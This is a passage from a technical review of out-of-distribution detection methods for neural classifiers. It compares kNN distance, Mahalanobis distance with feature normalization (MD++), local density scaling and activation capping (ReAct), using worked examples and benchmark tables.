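|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 55.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Energy score | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 55.8% | 87.4% |
| kNN distance | 59.8% | 68.9% | 78.2% | 10.9% | 54.7% |

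Here kNN has the lowest average only because of Textures. Over the other three sets it averages 68.9%, slightly worse than softmax confidence at 66.6% and much worse than the energy score at 60.0%. The energy score also has a higher average AUROC than kNN across all four sets, at 86.2% against 84.4%.

The results in the Places column are weak evidence because Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in so many of that set's images. Textures has the same problem to a lesser degree, so a detector that accepts only 10.9% of Textures probably rejects many pictures that show an ImageNet object, perhaps because a close-up of a surface looks unlike most training photographs.

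The advantage on Textures also depends on the network. With a ViT fine-tuned on ImageNet, kNN had an FPR95 of 39.9% on Textures and 7.3% on iNaturalist, the opposite of the ResNet-50 pattern. It still had a lower FPR95 than Mahalanobis distance on all four sets, averaging 38.0% against 63.2%.

In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) applied kNN distance to sound. They trained one network to recognize vocal sounds such as coughs and another to recognize spoken keywords, and tested each on seven other audio collections. For vocal sounds, kNN averaged an FPR95 of 43.9%, compared with 64.4% for softmax confidence. For keywords, kNN averaged 17.0% and ODIN 20.0%, but ODIN did better than kNN on five of the seven collections.

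### How much comes from dropping the Gaussian

Sun and colleagues attribute the gain over Mahalanobis distance to dropping the Gaussian assumption. They applied the Henze–Zirkler test, which checks whether data is Gaussian in several dimensions, to the features of each class and rejected the Gaussian model at the 5% significance level.

This result is limited evidence because, with enough examples, such a test rejects the Gaussian model even for small deviations, and it does not measure how much they harm detection. The benchmark comparison also changed both the distance and the normalization, since kNN used normalized features and the Mahalanobis baseline, the original method of Lee and colleagues, did not. Müller and Hein later found that feature norms vary far more than the Gaussian model predicts, which suggests that differences in norm account for part of the performance gap.

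### Choosing k

A larger k averages out more of the chance variation in where the training points fall, but it makes the ball less local. Sun and colleagues tried ten values from 1 to 5,000 and chose k by validation, which gave 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These are about 1%, 40% and 80% of the training images in one class, so the results do not suggest a simple rule based on class size.

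Other studies have used much smaller values of k. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (Galesso, Argus and Brox, 2022) found that k = 3 was nearly optimal for detecting unknown objects in driving scenes, and performance fell for larger k. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) compared k = 1, 10 and 100 for a network trained on simulated radar images. One trained copy of the network rejected 30.2%, 26.6% and 24.8% of real radar images, respectively.

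The radar study also shows that the network does not necessarily misclassify an unusual input, as Postels and colleagues' tests showed for DDU's density. All training images had heavy artificial noise. When Rainey and colleagues removed the noise, the detector rejected between 48% and 92% of the simulated images at k = 1, although classification accuracy remained high. It rejected fewer of the real images, on which accuracy was lower.

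Published "kNN" results may also come from slightly different scores. *Catalyst* (2026) describes the baseline as the average distance to the k nearest neighbors and mentions no normalization. Sun and colleagues found that the average and the k-th distance performed about equally well, so omitting normalization would likely matter more than using the average.

### Memory, time and the 1% subsample

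The method's main drawback is the memory needed to store the training set. At 2,048 features per image, the 1.2 million ImageNet training images take up about 10 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. The Mahalanobis detector's class means and covariance matrix take up only about 25 megabytes.

A random 1% of the training features works about as well as the full set. On the ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues kept about 12,000 features and reduced k from 1,000 to 10. Storage fell to about 100 megabytes, and the average FPR95 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set. *MahaVar* also used 1% of the training data for its kNN baseline and selected k = 3 for every ImageNet network.

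The density formula helps explain this result. It depends on k/n, which stays the same when both numbers shrink by a factor of 100, so the ball keeps about the same size. With k = 10, the density estimate has a random error of roughly 1/√10, or 32%. But the radius depends on the d-th root of the density, which divides a small relative error by d. If the features vary along d = 20 directions, the error in the distance is about 1.6%.

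Search time was also modest in Sun and colleagues' measurements. An image took 7.0 milliseconds with softmax confidence, 10.3 with kNN on the full set and 7.0 with the 1% subsample. Mahalanobis distance took 35.8 milliseconds, even though an efficient calculation needs only about 6 million multiplications, compared with about 2.5 billion for comparing an image with 1.2 million stored vectors. The extra time probably came from the implementation or from additional steps such as input perturbation.

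A small subsample is not always enough. In a driving scene, every patch of the image needs its own search, and the patches are more varied than photographs of single objects. Galesso and colleagues found that detection was still improving at a million stored features, although the search was then too slow to be attractive. They also found that random sampling worked about as well as two methods that choose a representative subset, once the subset was large enough.

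### Distances in high dimensions

In a space with many independent coordinates, all distances become nearly equal. Suppose each coordinate is an independent Gaussian with variance 1. The squared distance between two random points in d dimensions averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). For 2,048 dimensions, this gives a typical distance of 64 with a standard deviation of about 1. The nearest training point is therefore hardly closer than an average one. Random variation in most coordinates can also hide a real difference in a few, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation.

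*How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) gives another example, with 50,000 points spread evenly in a 2,048-dimensional cube whose sides have length 1. A smaller cube that contains ten of them on average must have sides of length 0.9958, because 0.9958^2048 is about 10/50,000. A point's neighborhood therefore spans almost the full range of every dimension.

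Subspace Nearest Neighbor (SNN) changes how the network learns, so it is not a post-hoc method. An ordinary logit sums the products of all m features with their class weights. During training, SNN keeps only the s largest products for each class, so each prediction has to rely on a few relevant features. After training, the detector computes the usual kNN distance on the normalized features.

With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, SNN reduced the average FPR95 over six OOD sets from 47.2% to 31.3%. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 58.3% to 50.1%. On CIFAR-100, SNN worked best when it kept a quarter of the network's 342 features. Keeping only 5% was worse, presumably because the classes then lose useful information.

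Ghosal and colleagues ran a control experiment to separate the effect of using fewer features from the effect of which features are used. Training with a random quarter of the features gave an FPR95 of 42.2%, so using fewer features accounts for about 5 points of the 16-point improvement. Training with the least relevant quarter raised FPR95 to 64.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from which features the network learned to use.

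Galesso and colleagues found similar results on driving scenes, where kNN distances did not collapse to a single value. They compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with a ViT, both with 384 features. On RoadAnomaly, a set of road photographs with unexpected objects, average precision was 40.9% for ConvNeXt and 79.5% for the ViT. Average precision is high when the detector ranks the unknown objects' pixels first. Smaller feature vectors helped ConvNeXt but not the ViT.

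Galesso and colleagues suggest that the ViT benefits from its attention heads, which compute separate groups of features. When they divided ConvNeXt's features into three independently computed groups, its detection also improved.

Reducing the number of dimensions cannot help if ID and OOD inputs do not differ in the remaining ones. Yang and colleagues give a bound for this case. If nearly all the variation in the features lies in the directions that separate the classes, and OOD features barely differ from ID features along those directions, the two groups have almost the same distribution of kNN distances. This is feature collapse again, and changing k does not solve it.

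### Classes of different density

A kNN detector applies the same threshold to every class, even if some classes are much more tightly packed than others. Suppose the k-th neighbor is typically 0.1 away in a dense class and 0.5 away in a loose one. The threshold must exceed 0.5 to accept ordinary members of the loose class. The detector then accepts an unfamiliar input that is 0.4 away from the dense class, four times the usual distance there.

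Dividing by the local scale corrects this. The unfamiliar input gets a score of 0.4/0.1 = 4, and an ordinary member of the loose class gets 0.5/0.5 = 1. The local outlier factor (LOF) applies this principle by dividing the average density around an input's neighbors by the density around the input itself. LOF is close to 1 for ordinary inputs and larger for isolated ones.

*Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) applied LOF to network features before Sun and colleagues' work. For a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, LOF lowered FPR95 to 36.1%, from 46.2% with Lee and colleagues' full Mahalanobis method. Using a separate LOF model for each class, with cosine distance, lowered it to 34.1%. All three methods combined several layers with weights tuned on OOD images. The paper did not test plain kNN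 distance, so the gain could come from using neighbors at all rather than from LOF's local scaling.

Direct comparisons favor plain kNN distance over LOF. In Bukhsh and Saeed's test on vocal sounds, LOF had an average FPR95 of 70.7%, against 43.9% for kNN, although LOF used 20 neighbors and kNN used 100. Sun and colleagues used 50 for both on a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network and found a larger gap, 40.1% against 11.1%. One likely reason is that low density is itself a sign of unfamiliarity. If an OOD input lands near a few atypical training images, it can look ordinary to LOF because those images are also far from one another.

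Local scaling is more useful when some familiar conditions have very few training examples. In *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of factory machines, with 990 normal examples from one operating condition and only 10 from another. They divide the distance from a test recording to each stored example by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbor, and take the smallest ratio. A second variant subtracts the local distance instead of dividing by it. LOF, by contrast, chooses the neighbors before accounting for density.

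The table shows the average over five systems on four collections of recordings. The measure is the harmonic mean of AUROC and a partial AUROC that covers only low false-alarm rates.

| Score | Common condition | Rare condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 65.0% | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| LOF | 59.5% | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| Ratio to local distance | 61.0% | 60.8% | 61.5% |
| Difference from local distance | 62.4% | 60.5% | 62.0% |

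Every local method improved detection in the rare condition and worsened it in the common one. The correction adds almost no computation, because the detector can calculate the local distances in advance. *REB* (2023) similarly stores a local density with each reference feature to find defects in manufactured products.

Estimating the local distance from more neighbors usually made these scores worse. *Mind the Gap* (Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to neighborhoods that extend into another cluster, which happens quickly when a condition has only ten examples. Its method stops adding neighbors at a sudden jump in the sorted distances. This allowed neighborhoods of up to 64 examples without the usual decline, but the average score was only 66.1%, compared with 65.9% for a fixed neighborhood of two.

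Other recent methods change what the detector stores or searches. *OODD* collects features of likely OOD inputs during use and adjusts its scores with them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) searches for neighbors among logit vectors instead of features. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) replaces the stored points with boxes around regions of training features, a compromise between keeping the full set of points and fitting a single Gaussian per class.

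## What does removing feature length change?

L2 normalization divides each feature vector by its norm, so a distance computed afterward depends only on direction. It usually improves both kNN and Mahalanobis detection, because the features of familiar images can vary so much in length that this variation hides differences in direction.

### Why raw length misleads nearest neighbors

Suppose a kNN detector with k = 1 stores two training features, (6, 0) and (20, 0). They point in the same direction, but the second is more than three times as long. The detector scores an ID image with features (13, 0) and an OOD image with features (2, 3).

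| Test image | Raw feature | Raw distance | Normalized feature | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (13, 0) | 7 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| OOD | (2, 3) | 5 | (0.55, 0.83) | 0.94 |

With raw features, the OOD image is closer to its nearest training feature than the ID image is. The ID image lies in the gap between a short training vector and a long one, while the OOD image is near the short one because both are close to the origin. After normalization, both training features and the ID image are at (1, 0), and the OOD image is clearly separated from them.

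For two vectors of lengths a and b with an angle θ between them, the squared distance is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − cos θ)

The first term depends only on length. The second multiplies the effect of the angle by both lengths, so a wide angle between two short vectors can contribute less than a narrow angle between two long ones. Normalization sets a and b to 1, which removes the influence of length from both terms.

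Sun and colleagues measured the 61-point gap on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with supervised contrastive training (SupCon), which pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The average FPR95 was 38.5% with normalization, so it must have been about 99.5% without it. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, so raw distance did worse than chance at this threshold. ID features in this network were longer than OOD features, and long vectors tend to be far from one another.

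This is probably an extreme case, because the contrastive loss compares normalized vectors and so does little to directly constrain the lengths of the raw features.

### What a Gaussian implies about length

The Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by its variance, but this doesn't solve the problem of length. Müller and Hein start from what the Gaussian model predicts. If the features of a class are Gaussian with mean μ and variances λ_i along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the squared norm has

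mean = ‖μ‖² + Σ_i λ_i

variance = Σ_i (2λ_i² + 4μ_i²λ_i)

where μ_i is the coordinate of the mean along eigenvector i. With many directions of similar variance, the norm is nearly constant. For 1,024 features with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared norm averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45. The norm itself is then about 32, and it typically varies by only 0.7, or 2%.

Feature norms in real networks can vary much more than the fitted Gaussians predict. SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 features, classifies 87.1% of ImageNet validation images correctly, but its Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO, compared with 31.3% for a less accurate ViT. Müller and Hein drew random vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features and compared their norms with those of the real training features. The simulated norms varied little, while the real norms had heavy tails and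 averages that differed strongly between classes.

Differences in feature length also make the tied covariance a worse fit. If two classes have the same spread of angles but one has features twice as long, that class has four times the variance, and no single covariance matrix fits both. For SwinV2-B, the squared relative deviation of a class's variance from the shared variance averaged 0.26 over all directions and classes, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 51%.

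### Why the detector accepts short features

A long feature vector usually gets a high Mahalanobis distance and a short one a low distance, whether or not the image is familiar. To see why, multiply a feature vector z by a factor α. Its squared distance to the mean of class c is

d_c(αz) = α² zᵀS⁻¹z − 2α zᵀS⁻¹μ_c + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

For large α, the first term dominates and the detector rejects the input. As α approaches zero, only the last term remains, and it doesn't depend on z. If that term is below the threshold for even one class, the detector accepts every sufficiently short vector, whatever its direction.

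The threshold can easily be high enough for this. With 1,024 features, a training image's squared distance from its own class mean averages 1,024, and the threshold has to exceed the distances of 95% of ID images, including many with unusually long feature vectors.

Müller and Hein confirmed the effect by rescaling the NINCO features of SwinV2-B while leaving the ID features unchanged. At twice the original length, the detector rejected every OOD image. At about half the original length, it accepted every one. It still accepted them all at α = 0, where every OOD feature is the zero vector, although a detector that models tight clusters around the class means should reject that vector.

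The same flaw explains some failures on very simple inputs. Images with little variation often produce weak activations and therefore short features. Bitterwolf and colleagues proposed 17 "unit tests" made of synthetic images, such as noise or a single color, which any detector should reject. Müller and Hein count a test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of its images. The Mahalanobis detector failed 14 of the 17 tests on a ViT first trained to match images with captions (CLIP), 10 on SwinV2-B and 5 on a ConvNeXtV2. After normalization, it passed every test on all three models.

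### Mahalanobis++

Mahalanobis++ (MD++) changes only the vectors that enter the calculation:

1. Divide every training feature by its norm.
2. Compute the class means and the tied covariance from the normalized features.
3. Divide the test feature by its norm, and compute its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest of these means.

Normalization has no settings to tune and needs no retraining. The relative Mahalanobis distance also has a normalized form, which fits the background Gaussian to normalized features too.

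For SwinV2-B, normalization moved the feature distribution closer to a Gaussian and lowered the variance deviation from 0.26 to 0.12, which corresponds to a typical error of about 35%. It also spread false alarms over more classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the wrongly rejected images came from 634 classes with raw features and 728 with normalized ones. Müller and Hein treat all 1,000 classes as the ideal, but 2,500 rejections placed at random would reach only about 920, so their comparison understates how evenly the normalized detector spreads its false alarms.

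### The study of 44 networks

The main test covers 44 public ImageNet classifiers, with accuracies from 75.5% to 90.1%. They include ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts, Swin transformers and many ViTs. Some were trained only on ImageNet-1K, while others were pretrained on larger datasets. For each network, Müller and Hein fitted the detectors with and without normalization and tested them on the five OOD sets of the ImageNet suite. The table shows FPR95 averaged over the networks.

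| OOD data | MD | MD++ | RMD | Normalized RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five sets | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| Near-OOD | 62.5% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| Far-OOD | 29.1% | 23.0% | 30.5% | 29.3% |
| NINCO alone | 53.8% | 42.9% | 49.2% | 43.2% |

Normalization improved MD on 41 of the 44 networks and RMD on 39. MD improved most on NINCO, the set without ID objects, so contaminated test images can't explain the gain.

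Normalization also removed RMD's advantage over MD on near-OOD images. RMD was 3.7 points better without normalization and slightly worse with it. On these networks, the background Gaussian may therefore partly correct for variation in feature length. On far-OOD images, RMD gained only about one point from normalization.

The average hides large differences between networks:

| Network | MD | MD++ |
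|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, SupCon | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| SwinV2-L, ImageNet-21K | 41.8% | 24.7% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 43.2% | 28.1% |
| EVA02-L | 19.7% | 17.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |

The SupCon network alone accounts for about one point of the average improvement. Without it, the gain falls from 7.6 points to 6.6.

The average effect has the same direction in other studies, but its size depends heavily on which networks they include. *MahaVar* tests a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B, and finds that average FPR95 falls from 62.9% with MD to 47.4% with MD++. On the 12 transformers tested by Janiak and colleagues, who also try intermediate degrees of normalization, it falls only from 37.2% to 36.0%.

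Normalization has a similar benefit on smaller datasets. It lowered MD's average FPR95 from 52.5% to 44.1% across eight networks trained on CIFAR-100, and from 33.8% to 24.5% across five trained on CIFAR-10. Müller and Hein describe the CIFAR-100 differences as smaller than those on ImageNet, although the average drop is slightly larger on CIFAR-100.

Normalization fixes the noise failures less completely than the three networks above suggest. Across the 39 networks in Müller and Hein's unit tests, it lowered the average number of failures from 9.1 to 3.3 out of 17 and raised the number of networks that passed every test from 4 to 19. But a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K still failed 15 tests, down from 16, and a DeiT3-B, a ViT trained on the same data, went from 14 failures to 15. Length can't cause the remaining failures, so these networks must map simple synthetic images to the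 same directions as training images.

### The augreg exceptions

Two of the three networks on which MD++ did worse are ViTs trained with augreg, a carefully chosen combination of data augmentation and regularization. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Their feature norms vary little and don't correlate with the Mahalanobis distance. The variance deviation of the ViT-B is only 0.05 with or without normalization. Normalization therefore has little to correct, and the large version was already among the best detectors in the study without normalization.

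A third ViT lacks this property, although it started from the same ImageNet-21K checkpoint as the ViT-B. Its developers fine-tuned it with a different learning rate and augmentation. It classifies slightly better (85.1% against 84.5%), but its norms vary widely and its FPR95 with MD was 54.2%. Normalization lowered the FPR95 to 38.2%. Müller and Hein do not know why the augreg recipe produces such regular features.

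Janiak and colleagues also found that normalization hurt two ViTs pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, by about three points each. You can't tell in advance from a network's architecture or accuracy whether normalization will hurt it.

### Is a better Gaussian fit the whole explanation?

Müller and Hein attribute the improvement to features that fit the Gaussian model better. This can't be the only reason, because normalization also helps detectors that don't assume a Gaussian, such as nearest-neighbor distance. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) finds that normalizing features before fitting a flexible density model also strongly improves far-OOD detection. According to the paper, a density model can mistake a perfect image of a cat for OOD just because its feature norm is unusually high.

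Sun and colleagues compared kNN on normalized features with Mahalanobis distance on unnormalized ones, which left open whether kNN did better because of normalization or because it dropped the Gaussian. When both methods used normalized features, MD++ had an average FPR95 of 34.9% over the 44 networks, against 48.9% for kNN. On the three networks in *MahaVar*, the figures were 47.4% and 63.1%. At least on ImageNet, kNN's advantage in the 2022 comparison therefore came largely from normalization, and dropping the Gaussian did not itself help. The tied covariance appears to add useful information about which changes of direction are unusual.

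### Are unfamiliar features shorter or longer?

Normalization discards the feature norm, which can help separate ID from OOD images. Several studies find that OOD images have smaller feature norms. Sun and colleagues saw this in their SupCon network, and Dietterich and Guyer saw it on CIFAR-10.

*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives the usual explanation, which is that cross-entropy training rewards large logits for the correct class, and longer features produce larger logits. The network therefore learns to produce long features for the training images, but not for unseen ones. The paper adds that unrecognizable or adversarial images can also activate a network strongly, so unseen images don't always have shorter features.

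Müller and Hein found the opposite on many ImageNet networks. NINCO images often had longer features than ImageNet images, both in networks pre-trained on larger collections and in those trained on ImageNet-1K alone. Only the noise images tended to have short features. Müller and Hein suggest that the earlier results came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Whether OOD images have longer or shorter features depends on the network and the kind of OOD image, so a fixed rule such as "reject short features" is unsafe on an arbitrary pre-trained network.

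The ordinary ResNets in the 44-network study suggest that useful information does get lost. The table shows FPR95 for MD before and after normalization.

| Network | Near-OOD, MD | Near-OOD, MD++ | Far-OOD, MD | Far-OOD, MD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.5% | 65.4% | 32.2% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 73.1% | 58.7% | 27.7% | 33.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 71.3% | 55.5% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Normalization improved near-OOD detection by 10 to 16 points on all three ResNets but worsened far-OOD detection, slightly on the largest network and by 11 points on the smallest. With RMD, far-OOD detection worsened more, by 14 to 23 points. These networks had passed all the noise tests without normalization. Feature length most likely helped the detectors identify far-OOD images in these networks, although Müller and Hein don't test this directly.

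The direction of a feature vector may carry some of the same information as its norm. In the study with normalizing flows, the density of normalized features still correlated with the original feature norm and with classification accuracy.

### A distance that stops growing

Normalization also gives up a guarantee. For a ReLU network, raw feature distance eventually exposes the ever larger inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Normalized distance doesn't have this property:

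1. Once the scaled input αx has entered its final region, the encoder is affine there, so φ(αx) = αu + v for two fixed vectors u and v.
2. If u is not zero, the norm of the features grows roughly as α‖u‖, and v matters less and less.
3. The normalized feature (αu + v) / ‖αu + v‖ therefore converges to u / ‖u‖.
4. Its distance from the normalized training features converges to a fixed number.

Take u = (3, 4) and v = (10, 0), with the training features (6, 0) and (20, 0) from the first example:

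| α | Feature vector | Raw distance | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (13, 4) | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| 10 | (40, 40) | 44.7 | 0.77 |
| 100 | (310, 400) | 494 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | (3,010, 4,000) | 4,994 | 0.89 |

The raw distance eventually exceeds any threshold. The normalized distance levels off at 0.894, so a detector with a threshold of 1 never rejects the input. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, or more than √2 apart if their entries are nonnegative, as they are after a ReLU. The squared distance in MD++ is also bounded, by 4 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance.

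The problem is worse if u points in nearly the same direction as a training feature. For example, if a training image is enlarged and v is negligible, its normalized feature stays almost the same. Softmax confidence approaches 1 and the normalized distance stays small, so both detectors accept the enlarged image.

Losing the theorem's guarantee matters little for ordinary photographs. It could matter for measurements without a fixed range, where a faulty sensor may return a value a thousand times too large, though a simple check on input magnitude would catch many of these cases. Many transformers never had the guarantee, because a final layer normalization bounds their features.

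### Using the norm as a separate signal

A detector can keep the norm and score it separately from direction. The block-selection method scores an image only by the norm of a feature map from one block of the network. To choose the block, it creates artificial OOD images by altering ID ones and picks the block where the ratio of the ID norm to the artificial OOD norm is largest. The method needs no real OOD images, but its choice of block depends on the quality of the artificial ones.

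*Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) combines the norm with three measures of angle in a support vector machine, a classifier that learns how to weight its inputs. The paper argues that a single measure becomes unreliable when there are many classes. But a support vector machine usually needs labeled examples of both in-distribution and OOD images, which would bring back the problem of tuning on particular OOD images.

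Liu and Qin's detector NCI scores the angle between centered features and the weight vector of the predicted class, with an optional filter based on the feature norm. Comparing NCI with and without this filter measures more directly what the norm adds. In *MahaVar*'s tests on three ImageNet networks, the filter lowered NCI's average FPR95 from 62.9% to 57.4%. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the filter made no difference, presumably because tuning gave it no weight. The norm therefore helped on ImageNet, but *MahaVar* chose all settings with the help of OOD validation images, and both versions of NCI did worse than MD++, which ignores the norm.

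Other methods change the training to make the norm more informative. Müller and Hein describe several that train the classifier on normalized features and then use the norm of the raw features as the OOD score. These methods are not post-hoc, so they don't apply to a network that is already trained.

### Centering before normalizing

Normalization depends on where the origin is. Subtracting the same vector from all features does not affect the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, because the class means shift by the same amount. But it changes the direction of every feature vector, so it can change MD++ considerably.

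Suppose the overall mean is (10, 10) and two images have feature vectors (11, 10) and (9, 10). The angle between these vectors is only about 6 degrees. Subtracting the mean turns them into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions.

Neural collapse provides a theoretical reason to center features. Late in training, each class's features tend to shrink to one point, and the class means are evenly spread around the overall mean, not the origin. *MahaVar* relies on centered features in part of its theory, but its detector does not center them because of the following results for MD++.

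| Network | FPR95, not centered | FPR95, centered | Norm of overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.1% | 75.3% | 21.5 |
| Swin-B | 48.3% | 47.8% | 2.03 |
| ViT-B | 48.9% | 48.8% | 1.67 |

Centering made almost no difference for the two transformers but made detection much worse on the ResNet, especially for far-OOD images. FPR95 rose from 24.9% to 86.3% on the iNaturalist plants and from 7.8% to 48.6% on Textures.

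*MahaVar* attributes this to the final ReLU of the ResNet, which makes all features nonnegative and places their mean far from the origin. That explains why centering changes the ResNet's directions so much, but not why the new directions are worse for detection. Perhaps centering magnifies small differences among features near the overall mean, as in the example, and so makes some ID images look unusual. *MahaVar* leaves the full explanation to future work.

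## What does capping or filtering activations change?

Capping limits how much any single feature coordinate can influence a detector's score. It often helps, because some OOD images push a few coordinates far above their usual range. But a cap that is too low, or a filter that discards the wrong directions, removes the differences that reveal an OOD image.

### Capping each coordinate

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) introduced activation truncation, which replaces each penultimate-layer feature z_i with min(z_i, c), using the same cap c for all coordinates. The method is applied after training and was designed for scores computed from the logits, such as the energy score.

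In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, all coordinates had nearly the same average activation on ID images, but on OOD images the averages varied widely and a few were very high. These high activations can produce large logits and therefore high confidence.

Capping lowered the energy score's average FPR95 on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures from 58.4% to 31.4%. The drop was smaller for networks trained on CIFAR-100 (71.9% to 59.6%) and CIFAR-10 (35.6% to 32.9%).

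To explain why the cap affects OOD images more, Sun, Guo and Li model an ID activation as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values replaced by zero. The cap then lowers the average activation by

σ · g(a) − (c − μ)(1 − G(a)), with a = (c − μ)/σ

Here g is the density of the standard Gaussian and G(a) is the probability of a value below a. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, doubling the spread σ from 0.5 to 1 makes the reduction nearly five times as large, from 0.04 to 0.20. For OOD images, the model also makes high values more common than low ones, which increases the reduction further.

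### Where the spikes come from

Sun, Guo and Li suggest batch normalization as one plausible cause. This operation rescales an activation z inside the network using its mean m and variance v over the training data:

BN(z) = γ (z − m) / √(v + ε) + β

The numbers γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a unit's activations have mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1 on training images. If an OOD image activates the unit at 1.2, the normalized value is 10 before the learned rescaling, because the stored statistics come from the training data and don't fit this image.

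To test this, they recomputed the statistics on a batch of OOD images. The spikes disappeared, and the energy score's average AUROC rose from 86% to 97%, compared with 93% for capping. But the test requires a batch already known to be OOD, and treating OOD and in-distribution images differently could itself make them easier to separate.

Networks without batch normalization showed similar spikes, so batch normalization can't be the whole explanation. Capping lowered FPR95 from 66.3% to 51.6% with group normalization, which uses each image's own statistics, and from 50.3% to 26.8% with weight normalization, which rescales the weights.

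### Setting the cap

The cap is a percentile of the activations on ID data. Sun, Guo and Li chose the 90th percentile from seven candidates, using images of random noise as the only OOD examples. The table shows the results for the energy score on the real OOD sets.

| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 58.4% | 75.1% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.6% | 75.1% |
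| 95 | 1.50 | 35.4% | 74.8% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.4% | 73.8% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.1% | 72.9% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.5% | 71.9% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.6% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.7% | 1.2% |

The 90th percentile was also best on the real OOD sets. A cap at that level lowers a tenth of all ID activations, or about 205 of the 2,048 features in an average image, so it affects more than rare outliers. The classifier can avoid the small loss of accuracy by using the uncapped features for any image the detector accepts.

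Capping activations at the 65th percentile makes detection worse than using no cap. When the cap is at the 10th percentile, most coordinates equal the cap, and the features no longer separate even the training classes.

### One spike in a normalized vector

L2 normalization doesn't remove a spike. The vector (10, 1, 1, 1) has norm 10.15, so it becomes (0.985, 0.099, 0.099, 0.099). The first coordinate still accounts for 97% of the squared length, so the other three hardly affect the direction.

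With a cap of 2, the order of the two steps matters:

- **Cap, then normalize.** The vector becomes (2, 1, 1, 1) and then (0.76, 0.38, 0.38, 0.38). The first coordinate is now twice as large as the others and accounts for 57% of the squared length.
- **Normalize, then cap.** Every normalized coordinate is already below 2, so the cap does nothing. A cap fitted to normalized ID features might be 0.6, which gives (0.6, 0.099, 0.099, 0.099). The first coordinate is still six times as large as the others, and the vector no longer has length 1.

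If the features are normalized before capping, a spike in one coordinate shrinks the others before the cap applies. Normalizing again doesn't undo this, because it leaves the ratios between coordinates unchanged. ReAct is defined on the raw penultimate features, so a kNN detector that follows the definition caps before normalizing.

### Why a distance can improve

Sun and colleagues added activation truncation to their kNN detector on the SupCon ResNet-50. Average FPR95 on the same four OOD sets fell from 38.5% to 26.5%, and AUROC rose from 90.9% to 93.8%.

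Capping can help a detector based on Euclidean distance, even though a spike should make an OOD image easier to detect by distance. Euclidean distance adds up squared differences, so a difference of 8 in one coordinate counts as much as differences of 1 in 64 coordinates. If large activations vary for reasons unrelated to familiarity, they can hide more useful differences in other coordinates. An ideal detector would never benefit from capping, because capping can only remove information.

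Two examples with a cap of 2 show that the distance can change in either direction:

| Test feature | Training feature | Distance, normalized | Distance, capped and normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0, 2) | (6, 2, 2, 0) | 0.48 | 1.09 |
| (10, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.85 | 0.33 |

In the first row, both vectors have a large first coordinate, which makes them look similar although they differ in the other three. Capping makes them look less similar, so the test image becomes easier to detect if it is OOD.

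In the second row, the vectors differ only in the spike, and capping brings them closer. If the test image is an ID image with an unusually high activation, this helps because the detector is less likely to reject it. If the image is OOD, capping removes most of the evidence that it is OOD. When the feature vectors of two inputs differ only above the cap, capping makes the vectors identical, as in feature collapse.

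The kNN result doesn't show whether capping moved OOD images farther away, brought ID images closer together, or did both. Comparing the two groups' distances before and after capping would show which happened.

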